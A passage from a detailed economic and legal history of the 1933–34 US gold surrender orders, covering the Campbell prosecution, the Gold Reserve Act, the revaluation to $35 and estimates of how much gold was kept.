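| Main duty | Deliver gold by 1 May | Report gold within 15 days, and hold none after 30 days without a licence |
| Who had to act | Owners | Owners, and anyone in possession of another person's gold |
| Gold acquired later | Deliver it within three days | Do not acquire it without a licence, with small exceptions |
| Small holdings | $100 in coin and certificates | $100 in coin, bullion and certificates |
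| Gold for trades | Keep a reasonable amount | Apply for a licence to hold more than $100 |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and ten years | The same |

Holders had to file sworn reports, called returns, with the local collector of internal revenue, a federal tax official. They had to state their name and address and the kind, amount and location of the gold. They also had to explain what transaction they needed the gold for and why other money would not do. They did not have to report collectors' coins or gold already under licence.

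An owner's return also served as a licence application, so a manufacturer that needed gold could use the same form to report its holdings and ask to keep them. Returns were due within fifteen days of 28 August, which would be 12 September, but Time gives the deadline as 18 September. The Treasury could extend the deadline and presumably did.

The August order made it illegal to hold gold without a licence but did not tell owners to deliver it. Because the order also restricted buying and exporting gold, an owner without a licence had little choice but to take the metal to a bank. The practical result was much the same as in April, but the August order seemed to have a stronger legal basis. Section 5(b) did not mention delivery, but it did give the President the power to investigate, which covered the duty to report, and the power to prohibit, which covered the ban on holding.

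Under the new order, someone who needed gold for a necessary transaction could get a licence to acquire it only after showing that he had surrendered an equal amount since 9 March. The order also applied to gold in places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which the April order had not reached. Residents there could keep their gold without reporting it, but a New Yorker with coins in Honolulu now had to report them.

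Changes in the gold market made hidden gold a more urgent problem. The dollar had fallen since the spring, so gold sold abroad for more than the $20.67 an ounce that American banks paid for surrendered coin. On 29 August, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 6261* (1933) authorised the Treasury to sell newly mined gold on consignment for its producers. The Hokitika Guardian's *FREE GOLD MARKET* (1933) reported that miners would get the higher world price and that Roosevelt had tightened the hoarding rules to protect the new arrangement. A hoarder could melt down $20 coins and try to pass the metal off as newly mined gold.

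A duty to report made prosecution easier. To convict someone of failing to deliver gold, the government had to show that he owned it, that no exemption covered it, and that he had wilfully kept it past the deadline. He could claim that he had spent it or needed it for his business. The August order required anyone who needed gold for his business to say so by a fixed date, and made it an offence not to. Prosecutors still had to prove that he held the gold and had acted wilfully, but they no longer had to argue about how much a jeweller could reasonably keep in stock. The Salt Lake Telegram reported the change on 7 September under the headline *Punishing of Gold Hoarders Simplified* (1933).

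A bank or lawyer who held bars for a client also had to report the amount and the client's name and address, which gave the government a second source of information about the same gold. If the bank reported $50,000 and the client reported nothing, a clerk could find the offence by comparing two forms. The April order had not allowed this check, because the withdrawal lists did not show where the gold was now.

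The returns were public records, but outsiders could inspect them only if the President allowed it. The government could therefore threaten publicity again without exposing everyone who filed.

The reporting duty, too, gave some owners a reason to stay silent. An owner who had ignored the 1 May deadline would have to admit under oath that he had kept gold he should have delivered, and the August order expressly preserved his liability for that. He might well be too frightened to report. The duty also did little to expose gold that only its owner knew about. If a man had bought coins years earlier, buried them in his garden and told nobody, no bank could report him and no list would show a withdrawal.

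## September 1933 to January 1934: a failed prosecution, a new order and a higher gold price

The August order worked much better against gold stored at a bank. The first person charged under it was Frederick Campbell, the New York lawyer whose bank, Chase National, refused to return his 27 gold bars.

### Campbell's 27 bars

Campbell deposited thirteen bars on 11 October 1932 and fourteen more on 25 January 1933. According to Time's *Gold Indictment No. 1*, he brought the first thirteen with an armed guard, just after exchanging gold certificates for them at the Federal Reserve Bank. Chase charged him a fee and promised in writing to return the bars on demand. The withdrawal lists of March 1933 would not have included him, because they went back only to 1 February.

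Reports at the time gave the gold's value in dollars, not its weight. Time put it at $135,000 at the old price, about $5,000 a bar, which works out at roughly 6,500 ounces or 200 kilograms. Time also gave a current value of $200,574.34, while the Hawera Star's *Charge of Hoarding* (1933), a cable from New York, gave $209,000. For 6,500 ounces, those values imply $31 and $32 an ounce, which are believable world prices for that September. Some later accounts give about 5,000 ounces, but that would imply a price of at least $40 an ounce, more than gold fetched even after the revaluation.

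On 12 September the Treasury extended the deadline for reporting gold to 18 September. The next day Chase sent Campbell the form and explained that both he and the bank had to report the bars, and that the bank would soon have to surrender any gold not covered by a licence. Campbell replied on 16 September, demanding his bars. Chase refused two days later and sent him a copy of the return it was filing.

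Campbell sued the bank on 26 September, and within two days a grand jury indicted him for failing to report his gold. Time and the Hawera Star date the indictment to 27 September, but the judge's opinion gives 28 September. The session took 18 minutes, according to Time. The Hawera Star called the indictment the country's first for gold hoarding and reported that Campbell did not care if he went to jail for his constitutional rights.

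The facts were easy to prove. Chase had reported the bars, while Campbell had not and had stated in his own lawsuit that he owned them. On 5 October the grand jury replaced the indictment with one that repeated the charge of failing to report and added a charge of continuing to own gold without a licence after the August order's thirty days had run out. The grand jury had probably left out the second charge before because the thirty days had only just ended when it first met.

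### What Judge Woolsey decided

Campbell, who argued his own case, also sued the US attorney to stop the prosecution. Judge Woolsey (1933) ruled on all these matters together on 16 November in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York*.

He dismissed both of Campbell's lawsuits without reaching the constitutional question. The claim against Chase was a dispute between two New Yorkers about a storage contract, which belonged in a state court. The suit against the US attorney was unnecessary, because Campbell could make the same arguments in the criminal case, where he had filed a demurrer, an argument that a charge fails in law even if every fact in it is true.

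Most of Campbell's arguments failed. He said that gold bars, unlike coins, were an ordinary commodity that only the states could regulate. Woolsey replied that Congress could control bullion because it affected money, as the government could coin it or issue certificates against it. He relied partly on a case in which the Supreme Court had allowed the Philippine government to stop owners from exporting silver coins, even though the silver in them was worth more in Hong Kong than their face value in Manila.

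Woolsey let the charge of failing to report stand because Section 5(b) expressly allowed the President to demand information under oath. Campbell objected that filing a return would have forced him to admit that he had broken the April order. Woolsey answered that Campbell should have filed one anyway and objected on the form to any question he thought the government had no right to ask.

Woolsey dismissed the charge of owning gold without a licence. Under the August order, people could not keep "any interest, legal or equitable" in unlicensed gold after thirty days. Woolsey called this a requisition rather than a prohibition, because an owner could comply only by giving up the gold. Only the Secretary of the Treasury could requisition gold, and he had not done so.

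Time had expected prosecutors to charge Campbell with hoarding under the April order as well, but they did not. Woolsey still remarked that the April order was also a requisition and was invalid for the same reason. The remark did not bind other courts, because nobody in the case was charged under that order, but it was awkward for the government, which had spent the summer threatening people with prison for disobeying the order.

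The order came from the President and not from a Secretary he had appointed, and Woolsey thought this determined whether owners had a right to payment. When an official takes property for public use, the law treats the government as having promised just compensation, which the owner can sue for, only if the official had authority to take it.

Woolsey's example came from Alaska, where in 1900 an army general took over a mining company's claim as part of the site for a post and promised the company would be paid. The Supreme Court later held that the government owed nothing for the seizure until the Secretary of War, who, unlike the general, had the power to take land, had approved it.

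On this reasoning, Campbell could go to prison for keeping his bars but would have no enforceable right to payment if he gave them up. Woolsey considered this confiscatory. Campbell would probably have been paid something, since banks had been paying $20.67 an ounce for surrendered gold since April. The more likely harm was that he could not have sued for more, when gold was worth over $30 an ounce abroad.

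The government lost one of its two charges, but the opinion still helped it. Woolsey had held that Congress could make people surrender gold and that the President could make them report it. He added that the Secretary would learn from the returns where to send his demands. To compel surrender, the government now needed only an order from the right official.

### The Treasury's own order

Henry Morgenthau Jr., the Acting Secretary of the Treasury, issued that order on 28 December, six weeks after the ruling. He cited section 11(n), and Roosevelt approved the order. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent the text to banks the same day in *Order of the Secretary of the Treasury* (1933).

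Woolsey's decision was probably one reason for the order. Another was that the government was preparing to raise the price of gold. By mid-December, officials were discussing who should receive the profit from the increase, and anyone still holding gold when the price rose would have a claim to some of that profit.

The new order was stricter than the April order. It required people to deliver their gold "forthwith", and it dropped the $100 allowance for coin and certificates, so people had to give up even the small amounts they had lawfully kept since the spring. It also covered foreign gold coins. It still exempted bullion held under licence, finished articles such as jewellery, and up to $100 in scrap gold.

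Collectors could keep rare coins, but the Treasury at first excluded all $2.50 pieces from this exemption. Two weeks later it let a collector keep up to four $2.50 pieces of the same date, design and mint as part of a wider collection. This rule was more precise than the one in the April order.

Owners again took their gold to a Reserve Bank or a member bank, but they had to wait for payment. The owner and the bank signed a confirmation and posted it to Washington the same day, and the Treasury paid once the confirmation arrived. Morgenthau also asked banks to telephone or telegraph every customer they had reason to believe held gold.

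The penalty was now the one in section 11(n), twice the value of the gold. For Campbell's bars, that would have been about $270,000 at the old price. The Treasury did not need to sue him, because Chase handed over the bars on 2 January, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank* (1934) records.

Campbell kept trying to recover his gold. He told the appeal court that money was no substitute because nobody could lawfully buy replacement gold. In June 1934, the court upheld the dismissal of his suit against the bank. The Supreme Court declined to hear either of his civil cases that October, according to *Constitutional Law* (1934), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*. The appeal in the criminal case was also dismissed. It is unclear whether he ever stood trial for failing to report the gold.

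### How the Treasury treated late gold

The December order set no final date. On 15 January, Morgenthau, by then Treasury Secretary, fixed the deadline at midnight on 17 January, giving owners two days' notice. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Order of the Secretary of the Treasury* (1934), if gold arrived later, the Treasury could pay the owner in full, in part or not at all, put whatever it withheld towards the penalty, and sue for the rest.

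Morgenthau was milder in practice. On 17 January he telegraphed instructions for banks to keep paying face value for coin and certificates turned in late, and $20.67 an ounce for late bullion. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Order of Secretary of the Treasury* (1934) passed these instructions on to its banks. Morgenthau reserved the right to change the terms, so late owners could expect payment but had no guarantee of it.

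The price of gold rose to $35 on 31 January. The next day Morgenthau told the Reserve Banks that gold surrendered late would bring only the old price. He also required them to record each late owner's name, address and amount of gold, and to obtain a signed statement explaining the delay. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Information from the Secretary of the Treasury Relative to Names and Addresses* (1934) told banks to send in the gold they already had and to include a statement from the owner with every later shipment.

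Paying late owners $35 an ounce would have rewarded them for disobedience. Someone who delivered 100 ounces on time received $2,067, and a neighbour who ignored every order for nine months would have received $3,500. People would have remembered that the next time the government asked for something. Morgenthau's rule avoided this, but it gave people who still had gold less reason to come forward, because they would receive the old price and have to sign what amounted to a confession.

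An owner could not easily avoid the rule by selling gold to a mint as if it were new. From 31 January the mints paid $35 an ounce for newly mined gold, scrap and imports, but they could not buy gold that anyone had held in breach of the earlier orders. Sellers had to swear where their gold came from.

### The Gold Reserve Act

By then, private owners held only a small part of the country's gold. The twelve Reserve Banks held most of it, and the government wanted that gold too before it raised the price.

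Eugene Black, the governor of the Federal Reserve Board, described the dispute to a Senate committee in a statement that the Board published. On 14 December officials had proposed using section 11(n) to take the Reserve Banks' gold. Black objected, and the Board's lawyers advised that the section did not apply to the Reserve Banks. The Board wanted the Banks to give up the gold only under protest if the Treasury demanded it. Black urged Roosevelt to leave the decision to Congress. The order issued on 28 December exempted the Reserve Banks' gold, and the government dropped the plan the next day.

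Black did not object to the government receiving the profit. He thought the gold would be worth more because of government policy, not anything the Reserve Banks had done. He argued that Congress could give the Treasury the profit and leave the gold with the Reserve Banks, as France had done when it devalued the franc.

On 15 January Roosevelt also asked Congress for the Reserve Banks' gold, and on 30 January he signed the *Gold Reserve Act of 1934*, which transferred ownership of all of it to the United States. In return, the banks received Treasury credits for the same number of dollars, payable in a new kind of gold certificate. The banks could use these certificates to meet their legal reserve requirements but had no general right to exchange them for gold.

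The Act also put private dealings in gold under permanent control. Nobody could acquire, hold, transport, melt, import or export gold except as Treasury regulations allowed. The government could seize gold held in breach of the rules without paying for it, and the holder also owed a penalty of twice the gold's value. Section 11(n) had provided for the penalty but not for the seizure.

These penalties were severe, but holders also had to consider how likely they were to be caught. Someone with 100 ounces of gold hidden at home in February 1934 could surrender it for $2,067, if the Treasury did not claim a penalty for lateness, or keep it and eventually sell it abroad for $3,500. If the government found it first, the holder would lose the gold and owe $7,000. Someone who cared only about the money would do better on average to keep the gold if the chance of being caught was below about 14%.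 The real threshold was probably lower for a frightened family with no way to sell gold abroad, and higher for anyone who expected a penalty for coming forward.

People who used gold in their work finally got a clear rule. They could hold up to three months' supply, and no more than 25 ounces, without a special licence, according to a Treasury summary among press statements attributed to the White House (1934). The dentist in the previous section, who used 2 ounces a month, could therefore keep 6 ounces. He would have received $124 for surrendering that amount in May 1933, but buying the same amount from a mint in February 1934 would have cost about $211.

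The United States also stopped making gold coins for its own use, and the Treasury was to melt the existing ones into bars. The March 1933 ban on exchanging paper money for gold became permanent, except where regulations allowed the exchange.

One short section approved everything the President and the Secretary had done under the March 1933 Act. This helped repair the defect Woolsey had found, because Congress was now approving orders the President had lacked the power to issue. It probably did not help prosecutors much with past cases, because a court would have been reluctant to convict someone of breaking an order that was void at the time.

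### From $20.67 to $35

Roosevelt raised the gold price at 3.10 p.m. on 31 January, the day after he signed the Act, by reducing the legal weight of the gold dollar from 25.8 grains to 15 5/21 grains, both nine-tenths pure. The new dollar contained 13.71 grains of pure gold, so an ounce of 480 grains was worth $35.

Someone who surrendered 100 ounces of gold in May 1933 received $2,067. At the new price, which was 69% higher, that gold was worth $3,500, so they had received 41% less than its new value.

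The government had been paying some sellers close to the new price for weeks. On 2 January, the day Chase surrendered Campbell's bars, a federal lending agency called the Reconstruction Finance Corporation was exchanging its notes for newly mined gold at $34.06 an ounce.

| Date | Seller | Payment for 100 ounces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 1933 | A household obeying the April order | $2,067 |
| 2 January 1934 | An owner obeying the December order | $2,067 |
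| 2 January 1934 | A mine selling new gold | $3,406, in notes due on 1 February |
| 1 February 1934 | A mine selling new gold | About $3,491, less mint charges |
| 1 February 1934 | An owner delivering late | $2,067, after signing an explanation |

Campbell's bars were worth about $135,000 at the old gold price and nearly $229,000 at the new one. Chase surrendered them 29 days before the revaluation, which cost Campbell about $94,000 in new dollars, though by then neither he nor the bank could lawfully have waited.

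### Where the Treasury's gain came from

The Treasury gained about $2.8 billion. By Black's figures, the Treasury and the Reserve Banks held $4,013 million in gold on 29 November 1933. The revaluation raised the dollar value of that stock by 69.3%, or $2,781 million. About $2,477 million of the gain was on gold belonging to the Reserve Banks. The other $305 million was on gold the Treasury held for other purposes, such as backing the gold certificates still in circulation.

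These figures do not show separately how much gold the public had surrendered, because most of it was already in the Reserve Banks' total by November. The fall in gold coin and certificates in circulation gives a rough estimate. On 29 November, $311 million in coin and $217 million in certificates were still outstanding, a total of $528 million.

| Starting point | Coin and certificates returned by 29 November | Treasury's gain on them | Share of total gain |
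|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1933, the height of the run | $857 million | $594 million | 21% |
| 31 March 1933, just before the April order | About $230 million | About $160 million | 6% |

The estimates include gold that commercial banks returned from their own vaults but exclude private bullion, such as Campbell's bars, and everything people delivered in December and January. Even so, at least three quarters of the gain almost certainly came from gold that the Reserve Banks and the Treasury already held when Roosevelt took office.

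The share of the gain that depended on people handing over metal was smaller still. About $543 million of the $857 million was in certificates, and the Treasury already held the gold behind those. Once it stopped redeeming them in gold, it would have gained from the higher price even if nobody had returned them. The other $314 million was in coin, which the Treasury could profit from only if people handed it in. The gain on that coin was about $218 million, or 8% of the total.

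The Act put $2 billion of the gain into a stabilisation fund. The Secretary of the Treasury could use it to buy and sell gold, foreign currencies and government securities to steady the dollar's exchange rate. His decisions needed the President's approval, but no other official could review them. The remaining $0.8 billion or so went into the Treasury's general fund.

### Was $20.67 a fair price?

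The $20.67 price can be defended because it was the legal value of an ounce of gold in the United States when most owners delivered theirs. Woolsey described just compensation as the value of property at the time and place of the taking, which would rule out a price set nine months later. The Philippine silver case also supported this view, because the Supreme Court had not thought owners were entitled to the higher price in Hong Kong.

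Owners had also received dollars they could spend. By the end of January 1934, wholesale prices were about 21% above their low of the previous spring, so the $2,067, if kept in cash since then, would have bought about 17% less at wholesale prices. That loss was much smaller than 41%, and everyone else with cash savings suffered it too. In 1935, the Supreme Court would consider what an owner had lost if the law had never allowed him to sell at the higher price.

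On the other hand, owners who had chosen gold because they feared devaluation were right, and the government took their gold before the devaluation happened. It also set the price, closed the private market, and kept the profit when it raised the price. A private buyer with that much control would get little credit for paying the going rate.

Many critics go further and argue that the government planned this from the start. Their strongest evidence is the timing. On 12 May 1933, eleven days after the deadline for surrendering gold, Congress gave Roosevelt the power to cut the gold content of the dollar by up to half. Devaluation must therefore have been a serious possibility in Washington while people were still delivering their coins, but the public notices telling them to exchange their gold for paper did not warn them about it.

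This is still only circumstantial evidence about what Roosevelt intended on 5 April. The stated reason for the April order was the banking emergency, and gold had in fact been draining from the Reserve Banks a month earlier. A government would have called in private gold whether it planned to devalue or only wanted to protect its reserves. Congress also left the decision on devaluation to Roosevelt, who did not fix a new gold content for almost nine months. Black recalled that officials did not raise the question of taking the Reserve Banks' gold until December. It would be odd for them to have left the largest part of the plan so late if they had worked it all out by April.

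In his message to Congress of 15 January 1934, Roosevelt wrote that the government had called in private gold because it was responsible for keeping the nation's reserves safe. He also asked Congress to make clear that any profit from devaluation belonged to the government. By then he had good reason to present the collection of gold and the claim to the profit as parts of one sensible policy, so the message is weak evidence of what he was thinking in spring 1933.

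There is much less doubt about the gold people surrendered that January. In the same message, Roosevelt asked Congress to limit the new gold dollar to 60% of the old one's weight, which meant a price of at least $34.45 an ounce. On the same day, Morgenthau gave owners until midnight on the 17th to deliver their gold for $20.67 an ounce. The government was already paying miners $34.06. The legal price was still $20.67 only because Roosevelt waited another two weeks to change it.

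## How much gold was handed in and how much was kept

On 4 March 1933, at the height of the bank run, $625 million in gold coin and $760 million in gold certificates were in circulation. The Federal Reserve Board's final count, for 31 January 1934, was $287 million in coin and $184 million in certificates. The Treasury stopped listing gold coin as money in circulation when Roosevelt raised the price of gold that day. People had therefore returned $914 million in eleven months, leaving $471 million outstanding.

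The $471 million overstates how much gold people refused to surrender. Some of it was legal to keep, some was paper money in tills and wallets, and some of the coin had probably stopped existing years earlier.

For 1933 the Federal Reserve Board reported the return in four instalments.

| Period in 1933 | Coin and certificates returned ($ million) | Running total ($ million) | Share of the year's return |
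|---|---|---|---|
| 4–15 March | 370 | 370 | 43% |
| Second half of March | 260 | 630 | 73% |
| April to June | 175 | 805 | 93% |
| July to December | 60 | 865 | 100% |

These figures are rounded, but they agree closely with the month-end statements, which show a fall of $861 million between 4 March and 31 December. About 73% of the gold returned that year came back before Roosevelt signed the April order, because of some mixture of renewed trust in the banks and fear of exposure. The other $235 million came back over the remaining nine months, with two executive orders in force and federal agents knocking on doors.

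### Why the surrender rate depends on who is counting

A surrender rate needs a starting stock and an end date, and people at the time used several of each.

| Starting stock | End date | Returned ($ million) | Surrender rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,221 million in coin and certificates, 28 February 1933 (official July figures) | 31 July 1933 | 649 | 53% |
| $1,400 million in coin and certificates, early March 1933 (Time) | About 31 August 1933 | 840 | 60% |
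| $1,385 million in coin and certificates, 4 March 1933 | 31 December 1933 | 861 | 62% |
| The same | 31 January 1934 | 914 | 66% |
| $625 million in coin only, 4 March 1933 | 31 January 1934 | 338 | 54% |
| $760 million in certificates only, 4 March 1933 | 31 January 1934 | 576 | 76% |

The lowest rate, 53%, comes from the official July figures in *THE GOLD PROBLEM*. They start at the end of February and so leave out the last days of the run. Much of the gold withdrawn in those days came back within weeks. Starting from 4 March, with the same end date of 31 July, raises the rate to 59%.

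Time's starting stock of $1.4 billion is close to the 4 March total. But its figures imply that only about $500 million came back in the first 30 days, when about $625 million had come back by the end of March. Time had the total about right but credited the April order with roughly $125 million that had been returned before it.

The widest gap in the table is between certificates and coin. By 31 January 1934, about three quarters of the certificates outstanding on 4 March had come back, but only a little over half of the coin. A certificate was worth only its face value, whatever the price of gold, while the metal in a $20 coin would fetch nearly $34 at the new price if the owner could find a way to sell it. Certificates make up 63% of the $914 million, so the coin figure is a better measure than the total of how readily Americans gave up a valuable object.

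### What the totals contain

None of these percentages measures how far people obeyed the order, because the circulation figures cover everything outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks. According to Schwartz and Oliver (1947), in *Appendices to "Currency Held by the Public, the Banks, and the Treasury"*, that includes money in use, hoarded money, cash in bank vaults, notes that travellers had carried abroad, and money that people had lost or destroyed.

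The banks' share could be large. Schwartz and Oliver estimate that all banks together had $783 million in their vaults in June 1932, but the bank reports they used did not consistently separate gold from other cash. If gold made up 19% of vault cash, as it did of all money in circulation in January 1933, the banks had about $150 million in gold coin and certificates. That gold is not evidence of how households behaved. Taking it out of both the starting stock and the returns gives a return rate for everyone else of 58% between 4 March and 31 December 1933, compared with 62% when the banks are included. The true adjustment could be half or twice as large.

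The fall in the public's holdings of gold certificates also overstates compliance, because shops kept depositing certificates at banks with the day's takings. Those holdings would have kept falling for months even if nobody had known about the April order.

The public was also more cooperative than the amount of gold not handed in suggests, because some of it was legal to keep. Until the end of December 1933 each person could keep $100 in coin and certificates, and a million people doing so would have accounted for $100 million of the gold not handed in. Collectors could keep rare coins throughout. Time described the whole $560 million as held by "recalcitrants", but that sum was the official total of all gold coin and certificates in circulation at the end of August.

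The circulation figures exclude privately owned gold bars. When Frederick Campbell exchanged certificates for his first thirteen bars in October 1932, the recorded amount of gold in circulation fell, though he still owned just as much gold. When Chase handed the bars over in January 1934, the figures did not record a return. Nobody published a total for private bullion, so the share of all privately owned gold that was surrendered cannot be calculated.

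The largest uncertainty is whether the last $287 million of coin existed.

### The missing $287 million

At $20.67 an ounce, $287 million is nearly 14 million ounces, or about 430 tonnes. When the Treasury stopped counting this coin, the country's reported monetary gold stock fell from $4,323 million at the end of December to $4,035 million a month later, though hardly any gold had moved. The Federal Reserve Board then subtracted the same $287 million from its figures for every month back to 1914.

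In a footnote to its table, the Federal Reserve Board gave four reasons for dropping the coin. Two were legal. The December order had in effect banned the use of gold coin as money, and the Gold Reserve Act stopped anyone from putting more of it into circulation. Those are good reasons to stop counting the coin as "money in circulation", but they have no bearing on whether people still held it.

The Board's other reasons did bear on that. It was certainly right that the old figures were too high by whatever amount people had lost, destroyed or exported without a record. It thought this excess was large because official drives to collect gold, during the First World War and again since March 1933, had brought in less than the books implied. For 1933 that argument is close to circular, because the shortfall could also mean that people were hiding their coin, and the government had just given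 them a strong reason to do so. The wartime drive is better evidence, since owners then had less to fear, although they were under less pressure to give anything up.

The best-known challenge comes from the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in a long footnote to *New Deal Changes* (1963), a chapter of their book *A Monetary History of the United States*. They try to estimate how much coin could have disappeared innocently, and find too little to explain the $287 million. This was a change of view for Schwartz, whose 1947 study with Oliver had described the Board's revision without objection.

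In 1907 the Director of the Mint revised the official estimates of coin in circulation to allow for probable losses since 1873. Any lost coin still counted in the figures should therefore have been lost between 1907 and 1933, when reported coin in circulation averaged $490 million.

Friedman and Schwartz estimated the rate of loss using national bank notes, paper money that individual banks had issued since the 1860s and that the Treasury began to retire in 1935. At the end of 1960, $55 million of these notes were still outstanding. They guessed that about half would eventually turn up, which left something like $30 million lost over 97 years. An average of $369 million had been in circulation, so the loss was roughly a tenth of the average, or $1 per $1,000 a year. People presumably lose gold coins less often than paper, but even at the paper rate, 26 years of losses on $490 million would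 come to only $12.7 million.

Unrecorded exports were a bigger item. Before 1934, the gold coin that left the country unrecorded was mainly carried by travellers or sent home by immigrants. To estimate the amount, Friedman and Schwartz took an official correction for missing gold in 1873–1900 and calculated its ratio to recorded spending on travel and remittances. They applied that ratio to the same kinds of spending in 1907–33 and got $80 million of unrecorded exports. They thought this was probably too high, partly because exports accounted for only some of the earlier correction, and partly because the later travel figures included freight charges on imports.

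They also counted coin that people surrendered late, of which the Treasury took in less than $12 million at the old price between June 1934 and June 1960. The three items total less than $105 million, or about 36% of the $287 million. Friedman and Schwartz concluded that most of the coin had been "retained illegally in private hands".

The small amount surrendered after 1934 is weak evidence that little coin was left, although, as they acknowledged, it could be read that way. An owner who surrendered gold late got $20.67 for an ounce worth $35 and, at least at first, had to sign an explanation. From July 1954 the Treasury treated every gold coin minted before 5 April 1933 as a collector's piece, which also removed the legal reason to surrender one. Even people who still held plenty of coin would therefore have surrendered little.

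Friedman and Schwartz put the gold certificates still outstanding at the end of January 1934 at $178 million, slightly below the Board's preliminary figure. By the end of 1960 the total had fallen to $30 million, so more than 80% of those certificates came back. The officials who had written many of them off as lost or destroyed in 1933 were evidently wrong. Since most of the paper certificates survived, carelessness can hardly have destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars in gold coin.

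Deliberate melting is a better objection to the footnote. Jewellers and dentists used gold coin as raw material, and a loss rate taken from paper money leaves that out, unless the Mint's figures had already allowed for it. After subtracting the estimated exports and the coin surrendered late, about $195 million remains unexplained. To account for all of it, melting would have had to average $7.5 million a year for 26 years. That is 1.5% of the coin in circulation each year, about fifteen times the loss rate for paper. It is a lot of melting to have gone unrecorded, but it isn't absurd for a country of more than 100 million people, and the footnote has no estimate of it.

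The arithmetic also does not justify the word "illegally." Some of the missing coin was in collections that the orders expressly allowed. Friedman and Schwartz mention collectors but subtract nothing for them.

The Board's version has a worse problem, which Friedman and Schwartz (1970) point out in *Currency Held by the Public*. The Board deducted the same $287 million from every month since January 1914, so its revised figures do not join up with the published figures for 1913. If the Mint's correction of 1907 was right, the Board's series implies that the whole $287 million disappeared in the next six and a half years and that nothing more was lost in the following twenty. The Board no doubt wanted a simple adjustment and did not mean this literally, but if the coin disappeared gradually, the deduction should have been small in 1914 and grown each year. Friedman and Schwartz put the full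 amount back into their own series for 1914 to 1933.

The surrender rate for coin depends heavily on which of these accounts one accepts, especially for coin still outstanding just before the April order.

| Assumption about the $287 million | Coin that existed on 4 March 1933 ($ million) | Share surrendered by 31 January 1934 | Coin that existed on 31 March 1933 ($ million) | Share surrendered by 31 January 1934 |
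|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it still existed | 625 | 54% | 367 | 22% |
| $93 million was lost or exported, as Friedman and Schwartz estimated | 532 | 64% | 274 | 29% |
| None of it existed, as the Board assumed | 338 | 100% | 80 | 100% |

The Board's assumption implies that every coin in the country was handed in, including the collectors' coins that owners were allowed to keep, which cannot be right. Friedman and Schwartz's allowance leaves $194 million in private hands at the end of January 1934. The amount held illegally was probably lower, because some coins had been melted and others were in lawful collections. But the orders would look successful at collecting coin only if nearly all of the $194 million had been melted or was exempt. It seems more likely than not that people kept more than half of the coin that was actually still outstanding at the end of March 1933.

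The 20% figure that readers sometimes take from this dispute comes from an example in economist David Henderson's (2010) blog post about the footnote. Henderson supposed that the government had expected to find a quantity x of gold and found only 0.8x. When a commenter concluded that 20% of gold owners had defied the order, Henderson replied that the number was hypothetical. The $287 million happens to be about 21% of the coin and certificates in circulation on 4 March 1933, but that is a share of the money, so it doesn't show how many owners defied the order. It also includes the coin that Friedman and Schwartz themselves thought was lost or abroad.

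Henderson suspected that the Board preferred to rewrite its figures because governments dislike admitting that people disobeyed them. The Board made the change openly, printing the $287 million and its reasons below the table of figures. But the gap had several possible explanations, and the Board chose one that implied its own campaign had missed no gold.

### What appeals, visits and deadlines brought in

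The month-end statements show when the gold arrived. Certificates returned gradually through ordinary trade, so the coin column is a better guide to the effect of each measure.

| Period | Fall in coin ($ million) | Fall in certificates ($ million) | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–31 March 1933 | 258 | 367 | Bank holiday, request for names, banks reopen |
| April | 32 | 70 | April order |
| May | 11 | 43 | Deadline of 1 May |
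| June to August | 5 | 38 | Agents visit people on the lists |
| September | 7 | 10 | Deadline for sworn reports, Campbell's indictment |
| October to December | 1 | 19 | December order, issued on the 28th |
| January 1934 | 24 | 29 | End of the $100 allowance, deadline of 17 January |

Between 4 and 31 March, when the public had no legal duty to surrender gold, the amount of coin outstanding fell by more than three times as much as in the following ten months. These voluntary returns reversed the panic hoarding and brought the total nearly back to its 1931 low. Most of the remaining coin was older holdings that people had kept through both calm periods and crises, so the banks' reopening gave them little reason to hand it in.

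The orders did bring in some of this older coin, almost all of it around a deadline. Of the $80 million that came in after March, $74 million arrived in April, May, September and January, and only $6 million in the other six months. This pattern is fairly strong evidence that orders with deadlines had an effect of their own, since confidence in the banks did not surge again in January 1934, when $24 million came in.

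The January figure also doesn't prove that the people who handed in coin late had been breaking the law. The December order had just abolished the $100 allowance, so some of that coin came from people who had obeyed the law all along. About 240,000 people handing in $100 each would account for all of it.

The effect of the agents' visits is harder to judge. Time reported that known hoarders had surrendered $38.9 million by early October. If the visits began in June, that would be about two thirds of the $60 million fall in coin and certificates between the end of May and the end of September. Yet the stock of coin fell by only $12 million over those four months, so the visits did little to reduce it. The people on the lists must have handed over mainly certificates or bars, or else Time included gold that they had surrendered before an agent called.

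The effect of prosecutions cannot be separated from the effect of deadlines. September, when Campbell's case made the newspapers, would have been the one clear test, but the deadline for sworn reports passed on the 18th and a grand jury indicted him only in the last days of the month. In October, the first full month in which hoarders could read about the case, coin in circulation did not fall by even $1 million on the Board's rounded figures. The people who could be frightened may have already handed in their gold, or they may have been waiting to see whether Campbell would win.

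The statements also give totals in dollars, not numbers of people, so they don't show whether the government faced a few large holders or many small ones. Friedman and Schwartz's $194 million could have belonged to the 30,000 people who defied the order by Time's estimate, at about $6,500 each. It could also have been one $20 coin for every thirteenth American, kept as a gift or family savings. Agents with a list might have found many of the 30,000, but they could not have found nearly ten million people with one coin each.

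## 1935: what the Gold Clause Cases decided about compensation

After the revaluation, the courts had to decide whether the government owed people who had surrendered gold the difference between the old price and the new one. The Supreme Court came closest to answering on 18 February 1935, when it decided the Gold Clause Cases. Most of these were about promises to pay in gold. Only one concerned property that its owner had surrendered, and that property was gold certificates rather than gold itself.

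### The promise Congress cancelled

A gold clause was a term in a bond or contract that protected the lender against devaluation by promising payment in gold coin or its value. A railway that had borrowed $1,000 without a gold clause could repay it after January 1934 with 1,000 dollars that each represented 41% less gold. With a gold clause, it owed gold coins of the old weight or, if it could not get them, 1,693 new dollars, which represented the same amount of gold.

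Congress voided these clauses in a Joint Resolution of 5 June 1933, about three weeks after it gave Roosevelt the power to devalue the dollar and nearly eight months before he used it. The resolution declared gold clauses "against public policy", banned new ones, and let debtors pay existing debts dollar for dollar in any legal tender. It applied to federal government bonds as well as to those of companies, states and cities.

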